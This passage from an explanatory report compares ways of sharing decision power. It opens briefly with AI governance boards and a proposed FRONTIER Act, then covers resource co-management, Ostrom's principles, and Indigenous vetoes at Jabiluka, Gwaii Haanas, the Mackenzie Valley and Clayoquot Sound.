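Most of the people these boards are supposed to protect would have no part in running them. Austin argues that AI governance has to be representative, transparent and accountable, and cites a poll in which 86 percent of Americans supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". The poll suggests that the public would accept more delay than the companies or the White House have offered, though it can't determine which models are too dangerous to release.

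Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would receive every emergency order and a report twice a year, and the public would get redacted versions of the annual audits. This information would be useful, but it would not let people take part in a decision before a release. Supporters of the act could answer that Congress represents voters.

FINRA does a little better, because members from outside the securities industry outnumber industry members on its board. The AI companies could copy that rule without waiting for Congress. The people under discussion so far to lead their authority include a former secretary of state, two former White House technology advisers and a venture capitalist.

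## What is co-management of natural resources, and how well does it work?

In co-management, a government shares decisions about a natural resource with the people who use it. This seems to work well in many places. On coral reefs in five countries, co-managed waters held about twice the weight of fish as waters without local management. But many arrangements only let users advise the government, and co-management probably succeeds less often than the published cases suggest.

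### Why governments began to share decisions

Anyone who takes fish from a shared fishery gets the full value of the catch, while everyone who fishes there shares the cost of leaving fewer fish to breed. Suppose ten boats fish in one bay. An extra ton of fish earns a boat $1,000 but costs the ten boats $3,000 in future catches, or $300 each. The boat that takes it gains $700. If all ten boats take an extra ton, each earns $1,000 and loses $3,000. Villagers who share a forest face the same problem with firewood and timber.

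Until the 1980s, many scholars assumed that users could not organize themselves to solve this problem, so they recommended government control or private ownership (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010, *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*).

Government control often worked badly. It was expensive, and people resisted rules they had no part in making, as the anthropologist Nadasdy recounts in *The Anti-politics of TEK*. (TEK, or traditional ecological knowledge, is what Indigenous hunters and elders know about animals and the land.) Small-scale fisheries are especially hard to police from a distance because no agency can put an inspector on every boat. They account for 90 percent of the world's fishers and 40 percent of the catch, according to *Linking small‐scale fisheries co‐management to U.N. Sustainable Development Goals*.

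Some governments therefore asked users to help write and enforce the rules. Users often know things that officials don't, and they are more likely to obey rules they consider fair. Other governments had less choice, because courts began to enforce Indigenous peoples' legal rights to the resource.

### The Boldt decision

In the 1850s, tribes in present-day Washington State signed treaties with the United States that protected their right to fish "in common with the citizens of the Territory". Salmon then declined because of canneries, overfishing, dams, logging and pollution, according to *The 50th anniversary of the Boldt Decision is a celebration of Native* (2024), from the public broadcaster OPB. The state applied its own fishing rules to tribal members and arrested those who defied them. During the "Fish Wars" of the 1960s and 1970s, police arrested one tribal leader, Billy Frank Jr.,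 more than 50 times, KING 5 reported.

The federal government sued the state on behalf of seven tribes, and others joined the case. On February 12, 1974, Judge George Boldt ruled that the tribes could take up to half of the harvestable salmon, meaning those left after enough had escaped to spawn, according to ELR's *United States v. Washington*. For example, if a million salmon return and 400,000 need to spawn, the tribes may take up to 300,000 of the other 600,000.

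The ruling also let tribes that met certain conditions regulate their own members without the state. The state could restrict treaty fishing only when conservation required it and restricting everyone else would not be enough. An appeals court upheld the decision in 1975. Its opinion, *United States v. State of Washington*, notes that Boldt's court kept the power to review new state rules on treaty fishing in advance.

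The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington had to stay closely involved. It appointed a fisheries scientist to advise it and set up a Fisheries Advisory Board, according to its later orders, collected in *United States v. State of Washington* (1978). When state courts stopped the Department of Fisheries from enforcing some of its regulations, the federal court issued its own injunction in September 1974. In *Washington v. Washington State Commercial Passenger Fishing Vessel Ass'n* (1979), the US Supreme Court agreed that the treaties entitled the tribes to roughly half of the annual harvest.

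The tribes and the state now manage the salmon together. The tribes' power comes from a treaty right that a court will enforce, so the state cannot withdraw that power when they disagree.

### Where a real veto begins

Most resource users have much less power than Washington's tribes. Sen and Nielsen (1996), in *Fisheries co-management*, reviewed 22 cases from around the world and sorted them on a five-step scale by how governments and users made decisions.

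| Type | Who decides | Can users block a decision? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructive | The government, which then tells users | No |
| Consultative | The government, after asking users | No |
| Cooperative | The government and users, as equal partners | Yes, if both must agree |
| Advisory | Users, with the government's endorsement | Yes, by not proposing it |
| Informative | Users, who then inform the government | Yes, because the decision is theirs |

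The name of the fourth type is confusing, because users there do far more than give advice. Users who can only advise belong in the consultative row. BASU's *Fisheries Co Management* (2020) warns that such consultation can be merely symbolic.

A real veto begins at the cooperative step, and only if neither side can act alone. An equal share of seats does not guarantee a veto. First Nations, the Indigenous peoples of much of Canada, choose half the members of the Yukon Fish and Wildlife Management Board, but the board can only make recommendations. The territory's environment minister has to answer each recommendation in writing and may then ignore it.

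One fishery can also be at different points on the scale for different decisions. Users might decide which nets to allow while the government sets the total catch, so it matters which decisions users have a say in.

### Ostrom's eight principles

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed a shared resource successfully for a long time. The communities had few specific rules in common, but in *Governing the Commons* (1990) she proposed eight broader principles behind their success. Cox and colleagues later checked these principles against 77 cases. They counted a case in a principle's favor if the principle was present and management succeeded, or absent and management failed.

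| Principle | What it requires | Cases for each case against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear boundaries | People know who may use the resource, and where it ends | 5.3 for users, 2.2 for the resource |
| Rules that fit | Rules suit local conditions, and benefits match contributions | 5.0 for conditions, 10.0 for benefits |
| Participation | Most people whom the rules affect can help change them | 2.8 |
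| Monitoring | Monitors check on use, and they answer to the users | 3.8 for having monitors, 11.7 for their answering to users |
| Graduated penalties | Worse or repeated offenses bring heavier penalties | 2.3 |
| Settling disputes | Users can resolve conflicts quickly and cheaply | 3.2 |
| Right to organize | The government lets users make their own rules | 2.2 |
| Nested layers | Local bodies work within larger ones | 2.0 |

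The clearest result is that monitors were users, or answered to users, in 27 of 29 successful cases but in only one of nine failures. In one forest in Nepal, for example, local households paid and supervised two guards. In another, the local authorities paid the guards, users had no say over their work, and people were cutting too much by the end of the study.

Cox and colleagues also rated 91 studies from one to five by how far they supported the principles. The average was 3.73, a little below "moderately supportive". The 31 studies that never mentioned the principles supported them slightly more than the others did, which is some evidence that the average wasn't raised by researchers inclined to confirm a famous theory.

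The check has some weaknesses. Many cases lacked information on several of the principles, so each ratio rests on only 22 to 63 cases. Cox and colleagues relied on each case's author to judge success, and they left out cases with mixed or unclear results, which probably makes the principles look more decisive than they are. A resource's condition can also influence which principles its users adopt. In one sample of 95 Indian forests, those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards once a forest was in trouble.

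Critics have mostly objected on theoretical grounds. Some think fixed boundaries do not suit herders in the African Sahel, who share overlapping pastures and negotiate access as they go. Others worry that a community can participate only on paper while a few powerful people make the decisions.

### Do co-managed fisheries have more fish?

In 2011 Nicolás Gutiérrez, Ray Hilborn and Omar Defeo published a study of 130 co-managed fisheries around the world. They used research papers, reports and interviews to score each fishery on eight outcomes, such as community empowerment, sustainable catches, the abundance of fish and the price they fetched. Forty percent of the fisheries did well on at least six outcomes, 25 percent on four or five, and 17 percent on one or none. Strong community leaders, social cohesion, catch quotas and protected areas were associated with better results.

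This is an encouraging record, but all 130 fisheries were co-managed, so we can't tell from the scores whether they did better than fisheries without co-management. The total also combines social, economic and ecological outcomes, so two fisheries with the same score may have succeeded at different things.

In *Comanagement of coral reef social-ecological systems* (2012), Cinner, McClanahan and colleagues compared 42 co-management arrangements in Kenya, Tanzania, Madagascar, Indonesia and Papua New Guinea. They interviewed more than 1,000 people and sent divers to count fish. Of the reef users, 54 percent thought co-management had improved their livelihoods, and 88 percent said people mostly or fully obeyed the rules.

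| Type of reef | Sites | Fish (kg per hectare) | 95 percent uncertainty range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No local management | 26 | 177 | 116–261 |
| Co-managed | 27 | 350 | 265–450 |
| Closed to fishing | 16 | 619 | 417–818 |

The ranges for the first two groups don't quite overlap, so the difference is probably real, though it could be much smaller or larger than double. Co-management may not account for all of it. Communities may be more willing to look after a reef that still has plenty of fish, which would make the comparison exaggerate the benefit. If they act only once the fish are running out, as the Indian villagers apparently did with their forests, the comparison understates the benefit. Surveys of the same reefs before and after co-management began would help settle this.

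The answers about livelihoods and compliance are weaker evidence. Cinner and colleagues chose the sites for variety, not at random, so the percentages may not hold for coral reefs in general. People may also be reluctant to tell an interviewer that their neighbors break the rules.

Ostrom's principles had little relation to how many fish there were, although graduated penalties went with better compliance and several other principles went with better livelihoods. Fish stocks depended more on how easily people could reach a market and how heavily they relied on the sea. Good organization doesn't necessarily protect stocks, because a community can also use it to catch more fish. Ostrom edited this paper for the journal that published it.

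This partly conflicts with Cox and colleagues, who found the principles in most cases of successful environmental management. The divers' counts are better evidence about fish than an author's overall judgment, but they cover only coral reefs, while Cox and colleagues also included forests, pastures and irrigation systems.

Cinner and colleagues also found the lowest compliance where communities had exclusive rights to their fishing grounds. These rights were hard to enforce without a patrol boat. Some villagers explained that intruders in motorboats had gone by the time they paddled out to stop them.

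Later reviews are broadly positive. *A systematic review of co-managed small-scale fisheries* (2018) found that co-management increased fish abundance, catches and participation, and that a supportive legal framework helped it emerge. The newest, *Equity through Co-management in small-scale fisheries* (2025), examined 30 studies of whether co-management made fisheries fairer. Results were mixed, but fairness most often improved. It improved more often where governments delegated decisions to users or made them jointly with users, and more often stayed the same or got worse where governments only consulted them.

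That pattern suggests that users gain more when they have real power than when they are only consulted. But governments may also be more willing to share power with communities that are already fair and well organized. Only seven of the studies gave robust evidence that including more people in decisions made a fishery fairer.

### Who says it worked?

Reviews can include only cases that someone has written up. In *Reevaluating the Co-Management Success Story* (2003), Nadasdy reported that virtually every published case from northern Canada and Alaska was presented as a success, and that he had yet to find an account of a failure. But at conferences he heard Indigenous participants complain over coffee about the same projects officials had just praised on stage.

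Selective publication can make co-management look more successful than it is. Suppose half of 100 arrangements succeed, and researchers write up 80 percent of the successes but only 20 percent of the failures. They would publish 40 successes and 10 failures, so co-management would appear to work 80 percent of the time. The evidence is also geographically uneven. In 2011, so much of the data on the effects of fisheries co-management came from the Philippines that the remaining data supported few conclusions about other countries.

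People can also disagree about whether the same arrangement worked, so a researcher's findings can depend on whom they ask. Nadasdy followed a Yukon committee on wild sheep that some government biologists held up as a model. They valued the frank discussion and thought it something of a victory that hostile groups had talked politely. The Indigenous members, who had wanted to save the sheep, considered the committee an utter failure.

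### Can co-management leave power where it was?

Nadasdy spent three years in Burwash Landing, a Yukon village with about 40 adult residents. In 1995 the Kluane First Nation raised concerns about falling numbers of Dall sheep. Its members hunt the sheep for food, and trophy hunters pay large sums to shoot them. A committee of First Nation members, government biologists, environmentalists and outfitters (who run commercial hunts) met for nearly three years to recommend what to do.

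The Kluane members mainly blamed the outfitters' hunting. They wanted a ban on sheep hunting or, failing that, a quota. Elders remembered far more sheep than biologists had ever counted from the air, but the aerial surveys had begun only in 1974. The biologists would not accept a target they couldn't verify, so the committee set it at 1,314 sheep, the highest count in any survey.

The biologists were more trusting of an outfitter, who had a financial interest in a high count. When their 1996 survey found 147 fewer sheep than the year before, they accepted his guides' count of about 100 extra animals and concluded that the herd had not declined.

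By spring 1998 the government had acted on just one of the committee's 24 recommendations, a limit on all-terrain vehicles that was under consideration before the committee met. One outfitter had promised to kill no more than 12 sheep in the 1997 season but killed 17.

Nadasdy argues that co-management in general, not only this committee, can extend the state's power into Indigenous communities, because people have to adopt the government's way of working before they can take part. A village of 40 adults had to fill seats on many boards, and hunters had to express their knowledge as numbers and lines on maps.

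Local knowledge had little effect when published research did not support it. Yukon rules allowed licensed hunters to shoot only old rams with fully curled horns. Kluane hunters objected that younger rams learn from the old ones how to mate and survive. The biologists understood the argument, but they found no published research to support it and could not have defended it against the outfitters, so the rule stayed.

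The committee also limited what people felt able to propose. One Kluane member privately thought the First Nation should manage the sheep itself. He never suggested this at a meeting, because the committee's job was to solve a technical problem, not to reconsider who had authority over wildlife. He put his hopes in the First Nation's land claim negotiations instead.

This is one case, and Nadasdy does not claim that all co-management works this way. The committee could only make recommendations to a board that could itself only make recommendations, so the case is good evidence that consultation can leave power with the people who already held it, but weaker evidence about arrangements in which users can refuse. Other researchers reached different conclusions. In *Co-management and Indigenous Communities*, the introduction to a journal issue that included one of Nadasdy's papers, Spaeder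 and Feit (2005) wrote that the issue's findings did not fit neatly together or within any single theory.

### What a legal right can change

The Boldt decision shifted power from the state to Washington's tribes. The tribes had a right to a share of the harvest, and the state had to justify its restrictions to a judge, so the tribes did not need the state's biologists to accept their view of the salmon.

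The Kluane hunters also had a legal right, because Canada's Supreme Court had upheld First Nation people's right to hunt for food. This right exempted them from most of the territory's hunting rules but did not let them limit hunting by outfitters. By contrast, Boldt's ruling required the state to restrict other fishers before it could restrict the tribes.

Part of Nadasdy's criticism applies even in Washington. The tribes had to meet a court's conditions before they could regulate themselves, and disputes over conservation depend on the kind of science that state agencies also use. The JOLT News, a local news site, describes skilled salmon managers at every tribe. The tribes have had to build their own bureaucracies, but these have legal authority, which the Kluane members of the sheep committee lacked.

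The right has not stopped the salmon harvest from shrinking, however. According to The JOLT News, the total harvest in Washington's fisheries fell by 80 percent in roughly the decade before the Boldt ruling's 50th anniversary, so half of the harvest is now only a tenth of the earlier total. The ruling gave the tribes a firm claim to the catch, but much less say over the dams, logging and pollution that reduce it.

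## Have co-management vetoes held against mining, forestry and fishing interests?

Indigenous peoples have used vetoes and similar rights to keep a uranium deposit in Australia in the ground, to stop a herring fishery in western Canada, and to save the boards that license diamond mines in Canada's north. At Clayoquot Sound, on Canada's Pacific coast, logging fell sharply after First Nations gained a veto, but protesters and customers probably did more to cause the decline.

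A formal veto was seldom enough by itself. Vetoes held best where a court would enforce them, and they failed where a government wanted a particular project badly enough to exempt it from the veto in advance.

### The right to refuse exploration in northern Australia

In Australia's Northern Territory, the *Aboriginal Land Rights (Northern Territory) Act 1976* provided for the return of traditional land to Aboriginal people. Local Aboriginal people choose the members of land councils, which act for each area's traditional owners. To explore for minerals on this land, a company must first get the Territory mining minister's permission to apply, and then it normally needs the land council's consent.

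The current text of the Act, which the Federal Register of Legislation (2024) publishes, sets out how the owners decide:

1. The company gives the land council a detailed proposal, including its methods, its roads and the number of people it will bring.
2. The council holds meetings with the owners. The company can present its plans at first, but the owners can then shut it out.
3. The council can consent only if the owners understand the terms and agree to them as a group.
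4. If the council has not decided by the deadline, the application lapses.

The deadline falls 22 months after the start of the next calendar year, so the owners have between 22 months and almost three years. The two sides can agree to extend it. Because the project stops if the owners don't answer in time, a company gains nothing by waiting for them to lose interest, and a count of refusals would understate how often exploration fails to go ahead. Owners approve some projects, and companies have mined gold in the Tanami Desert for decades under agreements with them.

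After a refusal, nobody can apply to explore the same land for five years. The original applicant then has 30 days to reapply before anyone else can. If the owners change their minds sooner, they can ask the land council to have the minister lift the ban, as the Central Land Council's *The ALRA* explains. The minister must first be satisfied that the owners did not refuse simply to get more money. The Act also forbids payment for consent itself, although a company can compensate owners for damage and for the value of the minerals. These rules make it harder to use the veto as a bargaining tool.

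Owners could originally veto mining as well as exploration, but the *Aboriginal Land Rights (Northern Territory) Amendment Act (No. 3) 1987* replaced the rules on mining. Now, once owners have agreed to exploration, they can only negotiate the terms of a mine. If the two sides cannot agree within 12 months, either can ask for a serving or former Federal Court judge to settle the terms. If the land council won't sign the resulting agreement, the minister signs on its behalf.

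The Environmental Defenders Office, a legal charity, points out that owners therefore have to decide when they know least about the mine and its effects. As a partial remedy, the Act lets the minister cancel a project that departs so far from the original proposal that the council would have refused it, unless the national interest requires the work to continue.

The government can also override a refusal at the exploration stage by proclaiming that the national interest requires the project. The proclamation fails if either house of Parliament votes it down within 15 sitting days, or if a member moves to do so and the house does not deal with the motion in time. A government would therefore have to defend the override in public and win any vote on it in both houses. No government appears to have tried to override a refusal this way.

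Parliament exempted the Ranger uranium mine from the veto, so the traditional owners could bargain over terms but could not refuse the mine. A government inquiry reported in 1977 that the owners opposed it, but concluded that their opposition should not prevail. The government authorized Ranger under a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act. The mine operated for 40 years and closed in 2021, according to Resources Review's *New rehabilitation authority established for Ranger uranium mine*.

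The Act still treats part of Groote Eylandt, an island with a large manganese mine, in a similar way. Companies need an agreement with the land council to explore there, but an arbitrator can set the terms if the council refuses to agree.

### How the Mirarr won a veto at Jabiluka

The Jabiluka uranium deposit is next to Ranger, and Kakadu National Park surrounds both. World Nuclear News' *No extension to Jabiluka mineral lease* puts the deposit at more than 130,000 tonnes of uranium oxide, which makes it one of the largest high-grade deposits in the world. The area has ancient rock art, sacred sites and the oldest known site of human occupation in Australia. The Mirarr people are the area's traditional owners.

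The Northern Land Council agreed to a mine at Jabiluka in July 1982, in return for payments for local Aboriginal people. The Northern Territory granted a 42-year lease the following month. Energy Resources of Australia (ERA), which ran the Ranger mine, bought the project in 1991, according to ERA's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2024), a court filing.

The Mirarr have long disputed that they freely agreed in 1982. Their senior traditional owner, Yvonne Margarula, said in 2024, "My father said no, I've been saying no for over thirty years". But the land council's consent was legally valid for as long as the lease lasted, and it passed to ERA with the sale.

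In 1998 ERA began digging a tunnel to the ore, and Mirarr leaders asked supporters to blockade the site. According to *Mirarr people have won their battle against Jabiluka*, a strongly partisan account by the Communist Party of Australia (Marxist-Leninist), the blockade lasted eight months and police arrested more than 500 people. The protesters did not stop the tunnel, but they drew international attention to a mine inside a World Heritage area.

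ERA had other problems. It wanted to process the ore at Ranger's mill, which required the land council's consent, and the Mirarr would not agree. By 2000 uranium was also selling for less than US$10 a pound. The mining company Rio Tinto became ERA's majority owner that August and did not go ahead with the project.

In February 2005 ERA, the Mirarr and the Northern Land Council signed an agreement. ERA would seal the tunnel and restore the land, and it promised not to mine, or even apply for permission to mine, without the Mirarr's approval. In return, the Mirarr and the land council gave up payments they claimed under the older deals. The agreement took care over what would count as approval:

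- The owners must consider a specific proposal and consent as a group.
- At least six senior owners must sign a written record.
- A lawyer must confirm that the group had independent advice.
- The land council must confirm that the group followed its traditional way of deciding.

A company would find it hard to meet these conditions by pressuring one elder. If ERA broke its promise, a court could forbid the work indefinitely and cancel any permit ERA had obtained. This changes the earlier override calculation in an unusual way, because a canceled permit would leave ERA with almost no gain, *G*, from trying. The agreement therefore did not need to make *L*, the loss from a failed override, very large.

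Uranium rose above US$130 a pound in 2007, more than ten times its price in 2000. ERA did not mine, though it kept studying a possible mine, and one of its financial models, from 2022, allowed eight years before construction could start. The Mirarr had obtained their veto while uranium was fairly cheap, and it held after the price rose.

### The fight over the Jabiluka lease

The lease was due to expire in August 2024, and in March ERA applied to renew it for ten years. ERA argued that renewal would protect the Mirarr, because the 2005 veto would end with the lease and a future government might then let another company mine without their consent.

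The Mirarr strongly opposed renewing the lease. The federal resources minister advised the Territory to refuse renewal because the Mirarr were unlikely to consent to mining within ten years. The Territory's mining minister refused it on July 26, and *Australia rejects Rio Tinto unit's uranium mine lease renewal* reports that he called the federal advice and the wishes of the Mirarr "critical". The Department of Industry, Science and Resources announced that the federal government planned to add the site to Kakadu.

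ERA's argument had some force, because the veto was a contract with one leaseholder. The Territory had partly answered it in June by reserving the land from new mining titles once the lease ended, but a later government could reverse that. Under the Land Rights Act, a new company would presumably also need the owners' consent to explore, unless the government invoked the national interest.

The refusal immediately led another uranium company, Boss Energy, to withdraw its A$550 million offer for the site, according to *ERA scores win in battle to keep Jabikula uranium lease*. ERA went to court on August 6, and a judge kept the lease in force until the case was over. The governments' procedure may have been open to challenge, because they agreed in court that the federal minister had received five letters from the Mirarr's corporation and two prominent environmentalists and had not shown them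 to ERA before giving her advice.

Meanwhile, Rio Tinto raised its stake in ERA to about 98 percent in November 2024, when ERA sold shares to pay for the cleanup at Ranger, and then moved to buy out the other shareholders. Some of them still hoped for a mine. Zentree Investments led the opposition to the buyout and argued that Rio Tinto was undervaluing Jabiluka. It said the 2005 agreement only required the two sides to hold discussions in good faith and ERA to then take account of the Mirarr's views.

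A Federal Court judge rejected that reading in June 2026, in *North Limited v Zentree Investments Limited* (Markovic, 2026). She found that the agreement "effectively" gave the Mirarr a veto. They had to discuss a proposal in good faith, but they did not have to agree to it. She also rejected Zentree's argument that ERA's commitment was a "subjective decision" that a buyer of the company could ignore, because the contract restricted what anyone could do with the asset.

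The case produced some figures on how much the Mirarr's opposition affected the value of ERA's minerals, nearly all of which are at Jabiluka. An April 2025 valuation put them at about A$928 million without the Mirarr's opposition or the lease decision, and at A$333 million with both, a drop of 64 percent. That drop therefore reflects the refusal of the lease as well as the veto. Zentree's expert put the value without these obstacles at A$3.67 billion, about four times the April estimate.

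In May 2025, when the court canceled a hearing on the Jabiluka lease, ERA's lawyer told the court that Rio Tinto had repeatedly said it was not inclined to mine there. Jones (2025) reported in *Uranium miner to abandon challenge to Jabiluka decision* that ERA saw good prospects of a settlement. In June 2026 the lease case was still waiting on the outcome of the dispute over the shares.

Rio Tinto has its own reasons for restraint. In 2020 it destroyed 46,000-year-old rock shelters at Juukan Gorge in Western Australia, and its chief executive lost his job over it. It also has to work with the Mirarr for years on the cleanup at Ranger. The Greek Herald's *Federal Court dismisses Richard Magides challenge to Rio Tinto deal* reported that the cleanup could cost well over A$2.3 billion. The 2005 agreement has therefore never been tested against a majority owner determined to mine.

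Western Australian law gave the Yindjibarndi people a right to negotiate over mining but no veto, and the mining company Fortescue built four iron ore mines on their land without their permission. In May 2026 the Federal Court ordered Fortescue to pay them A$150.3 million (Xinhua, *West Australian gov't to appeal Aboriginal compensation ruling against mining giant Fortescue*, 2026). The Yindjibarndi had asked for A$1.8 billion, and both they and the state government have decided to appeal. The mines had destroyed 124 culturally significant sites, which no payment can restore. Because the mines produce iron ore worth billions of dollars a year, a company that expected to pay this much could still have decided to build them.

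### Gwaii Haanas and the herring fishery

Gwaii Haanas is the southern part of Haida Gwaii, a group of islands off British Columbia. In 1985 the Haida blocked a logging road on Lyell Island, and police arrested 72 people. Two years later the federal and provincial governments agreed to end logging in the area and create a national park. The federal government committed about C$106 million, including compensation for logging companies and money for the regional economy.

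In the Gwaii Haanas Agreement of 1993, the Haida and the federal government set out their competing claims to authority over the islands side by side, but agreed to manage the area together. The Archipelago Management Board has equal numbers of Haida and federal members, who decide by consensus. If they cannot agree, the decision waits while the two governments try to settle it, so either side can block a change. A second agreement, in 2010, extended this arrangement to the surrounding sea.

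The test came when the federal fisheries minister decided to open a commercial herring roe fishery around Haida Gwaii in 2015. Commercial boats catch the fish for their roe, while the Haida gather herring eggs on kelp for food and trade. There had been no roe fishery there for more than a decade because stocks were low, but the minister relied on a forecast that the herring had recovered enough. The Haida thought the recovery was too uncertain and asked the Federal Court to stop the fishery.

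On March 6, 2015, Justice Michael Manson ordered the minister not to open the fishery that year. He relied on the government's constitutional duty to consult Indigenous peoples and accommodate their concerns, which he found was heavier than usual because of the Gwaii Haanas agreements. The board's consensus rule did not settle the case, because the minister had kept her own powers over fishing.

The duty to consult came from an earlier Haida case about logging. In 2004 Canada's Supreme Court ruled that governments must consult First Nations even before those nations have proved their claim to the land, but it said this did not give them a veto. The co-management agreements helped turn the right to be consulted into an order that kept the boats away.

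The order also placed a fairly small burden on the industry, which lost one season in one area. Its boats could still fish for herring elsewhere on the coast. The Haida and the federal government have since written a joint plan to rebuild the stock.

### The Mackenzie Valley boards

In the Mackenzie Valley, in Canada's Northwest Territories, the federal government tried to abolish the regional board through which it shared power with the Tlicho, a First Nation whose territory lies north of Great Slave Lake. The Tlicho signed a land claim and self-government agreement with the federal and territorial governments in 2003. It took effect in 2005 and gave them half the seats, not counting the chair, on the board, which issues land-use permits and water licenses. The Ekati and Diavik diamond mines need its licenses, and the territory's diamonds were worth well over C$1 billion a year at the time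 of the dispute. The Gwich'in and Sahtu peoples had their own regional boards.

In March 2014 Parliament passed a law to merge the regional boards into a single board of 11 members, only one of them chosen by the Tlicho. The government argued that having several boards made the rules too complicated and discouraged investment. It included the merger in the same law that gave the territory control over its own land and resources. Many northerners wanted that control, which made it harder for politicians to vote against the merger.

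The Tlicho Government sued. Canada's constitution protects rights in modern land claim agreements, so an ordinary law cannot simply cancel them. The federal government replied that the agreement allowed for a larger board. This was a serious argument because the agreement did mention a larger board, but it did not specify how much say the Tlicho must keep.

On February 27, 2015, about a month before the merger was due, Justice Karen Shaner of the territory's Supreme Court suspended it until a trial could settle the question. Her order also kept the Gwich'in and Sahtu boards in place and delayed some unrelated changes in the same part of the law, including new penalties for companies that broke the rules.

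The case never went to trial. Ottawa appealed, but the government that had passed the law lost the October 2015 election, and the new one opened talks. Parliament repealed the merger provisions in June 2019, more than five years after passing them.

No court made a final ruling on whether the merger had broken the treaty. The injunction kept the boards running until a new government took office and was willing to leave them alone. If the old government had won the election and then the trial, the boards would probably have disappeared.

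### Clayoquot Sound

The veto at Clayoquot Sound, on Vancouver Island, was legally the weakest. In April 1993 British Columbia's government decided to protect about a third of the area's old forest and open most of the rest to logging. Two months earlier it had bought roughly C$50 million of shares in MacMillan Bloedel, the largest logging company there. Protesters blocked the logging road that summer, and police arrested more than 800 of them. In November the province's ombudsman found that the government had not consulted the local First Nations properly.

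The First Nations already had some legal strength. In 1985 a court had stopped MacMillan Bloedel from logging Meares Island, in the same sound, until it could rule on their claim to the land. In March 1994 the province signed an interim agreement with five of the First Nations and set up the Central Region Board to review logging plans and other proposals.

The board tried to reach consensus. If it couldn't, a decision needed a majority of all members and a majority of the First Nations members. Suppose five provincial members and five First Nations members vote on a logging plan. If all five provincial members and two First Nations members support it, the plan has a majority of seven to three. But it fails, because only two of the five First Nations members voted for it.

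However, the board's decisions went to provincial ministries as recommendations. If a ministry rejected one, the dispute could go to a council of chiefs and ministers and then to the provincial cabinet, which made the final decision. The agreement also needed renewing every few years. A government that wanted more logging could have reversed the board's decisions or let the agreement lapse.

It had good reasons not to. Environmental groups had taken their campaign to MacMillan Bloedel's customers, and in 1994 the British branches of two paper companies, Scott and Kimberly-Clark, stopped buying its pulp. In 1995 the province accepted all of a scientific panel's recommendations, which called for much lighter logging. MacMillan Bloedel lost several hundred million dollars in 1997, mostly for reasons unrelated to Clayoquot Sound, and announced the next year that it would give up clearcutting.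 It then transferred its local logging rights to a new company in which First Nations held 51 percent.

The board may have helped keep these changes in place, because companies had to write plans that First Nations members would accept. But the campaign, the scientific panel and the company's losses can explain most of the decline in logging without the board. In 2024, long after the interim agreement had served its purpose, the province and two of the First Nations protected another 76,000 hectares of the sound.

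### What decided the outcomes?

| Case | Right in law or treaty | Courts | Protest | Company reputation | Commodity prices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jabiluka | A contract, strong from 2005 | Upheld the veto in 2026 | Drew attention but did not stop the tunnel | Important to Rio Tinto | Low when the project stalled, later high |
| Gwaii Haanas herring | A constitutional duty, which the agreements strengthened | Decisive | Helped create the board, years earlier | Minor | Minor |
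| Mackenzie Valley | A treaty that the constitution protects | Delayed the merger until its repeal | Minor | Minor | Minor |
| Clayoquot Sound | A temporary agreement | Stopped logging on one island | Very important | Very important | The company was losing money |

Protest did more to create vetoes than to enforce them. The Haida blockade came eight years before the Gwaii Haanas Agreement, the Jabiluka blockade seven years before the Mirarr's contract, and the Clayoquot arrests less than a year before the interim agreement. Once a group had a right, it could rely on a few lawyers instead of hundreds of people willing to be arrested. This is important in disputes over technical permits, which will rarely draw a crowd.

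Courts were most useful when delay did little harm. When deciding whether to grant a temporary order, a Canadian judge weighs the harm to each side. The herring boats could fish elsewhere, and the Mackenzie Valley boards could carry on as before. By contrast, the West Moberly First Nations failed in 2018 to stop work on the Site C dam in British Columbia, a project then expected to cost C$10.7 billion. They had treaty rights but no veto, and the province had already spent billions on the dam. Someone with only a right to be consulted should probably sue before the other side has spent much money.

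Elections also affected whether vetoes held. A change of government saved the Mackenzie Valley boards, and the Territory government lost power about four weeks after it refused the Jabiluka lease. Its successor might have been more favourable to the mine, although it would still have had to follow federal advice on uranium.

Ostrom's principles fit parts of this record, especially her point that governments should recognize users' right to organize. But the principles mostly concern how users restrain each other, while these disputes were about whether an outsider would accept a refusal. Nadasdy's criticism fits Clayoquot Sound best, because cabinet kept the final decision there. It fits Jabiluka much less well, because the Mirarr could refuse for their own reasons without having to prove to a biologist or an engineer that they were right.

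### How much can four cases prove?

Four cases can show that a veto can hold against a valuable project, but they are weak evidence of how often vetoes hold. People remember these disputes because they were long and dramatic, and the Indigenous side got the better outcome in most of them. Vetoes given up in quiet deals with companies attract less attention. All four cases are also from wealthy democracies with independent courts. A similar right would be much weaker in a country where the government controls the courts.

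The outcomes don't show that every refusal was wise, either. ERA argued that Jabiluka's uranium could have produced a lot of low-carbon electricity and brought money to the region, including to the Mirarr. Someone who gives more weight to climate change than to the Mirarr's authority over their land might think the veto left everyone else worse off.

The Northern Territory would be a good place to look for a fairer sample. Land councils there must notify the federal minister in writing of every refusal and its date, so a researcher could check whether anyone later explored or mined the land in each case.

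## Do binding scientific catch limits hold better than advisory ones?

Binding limits probably hold better, but the evidence comes from comparing two systems, not from an experiment. In the United States, the councils that manage ocean fishing may not set a catch limit above the level their scientists recommend. Since Congress passed that rule in 2006, the share of fish stocks subject to overfishing has fallen from about 20 percent to 4 percent. In the European Union, ministers may set limits above what scientists advise, and did so for about seven in ten limits between 2001 and 2015.

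However, overfishing in American waters also fell for other reasons, and European ministers set catch limits closer to scientific advice over the years without a rule like the American one.

### Why fishers sit on the American councils

The Magnuson-Stevens Act of 1976 set up eight regional councils for federal waters, which generally run from 3 to 200 nautical miles offshore. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Regional Fishery Management Councils* (2026), the councils write a plan for each fishery, and the Secretary of Commerce approves or rejects it. The Commerce Department's National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) monitors the catch and can close a fishery early.

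A council's voting members are the top fisheries official from each state, NOAA's regional director, and people the Secretary appoints from state governors' lists. Under the U.S. Code's *Regional Fishery Management Councils*, the Secretary appoints 12 of the New England council's 18 voting members. Councils decide by majority vote, so those 12 appointees can outvote all the officials.

Many of the appointed members fish commercially, run charter boats or represent anglers. They are appointed for the usual co-management reasons: local knowledge and better compliance. But they also vote on rules that affect their own incomes, and having to disclose certain financial interests does not remove the conflict. *Drifting Off Course* (2026), a report by the conservation group Ocean Conservancy, cites a survey in which more than 90 percent of council members believed they represented a particular sector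 of the fishing industry.

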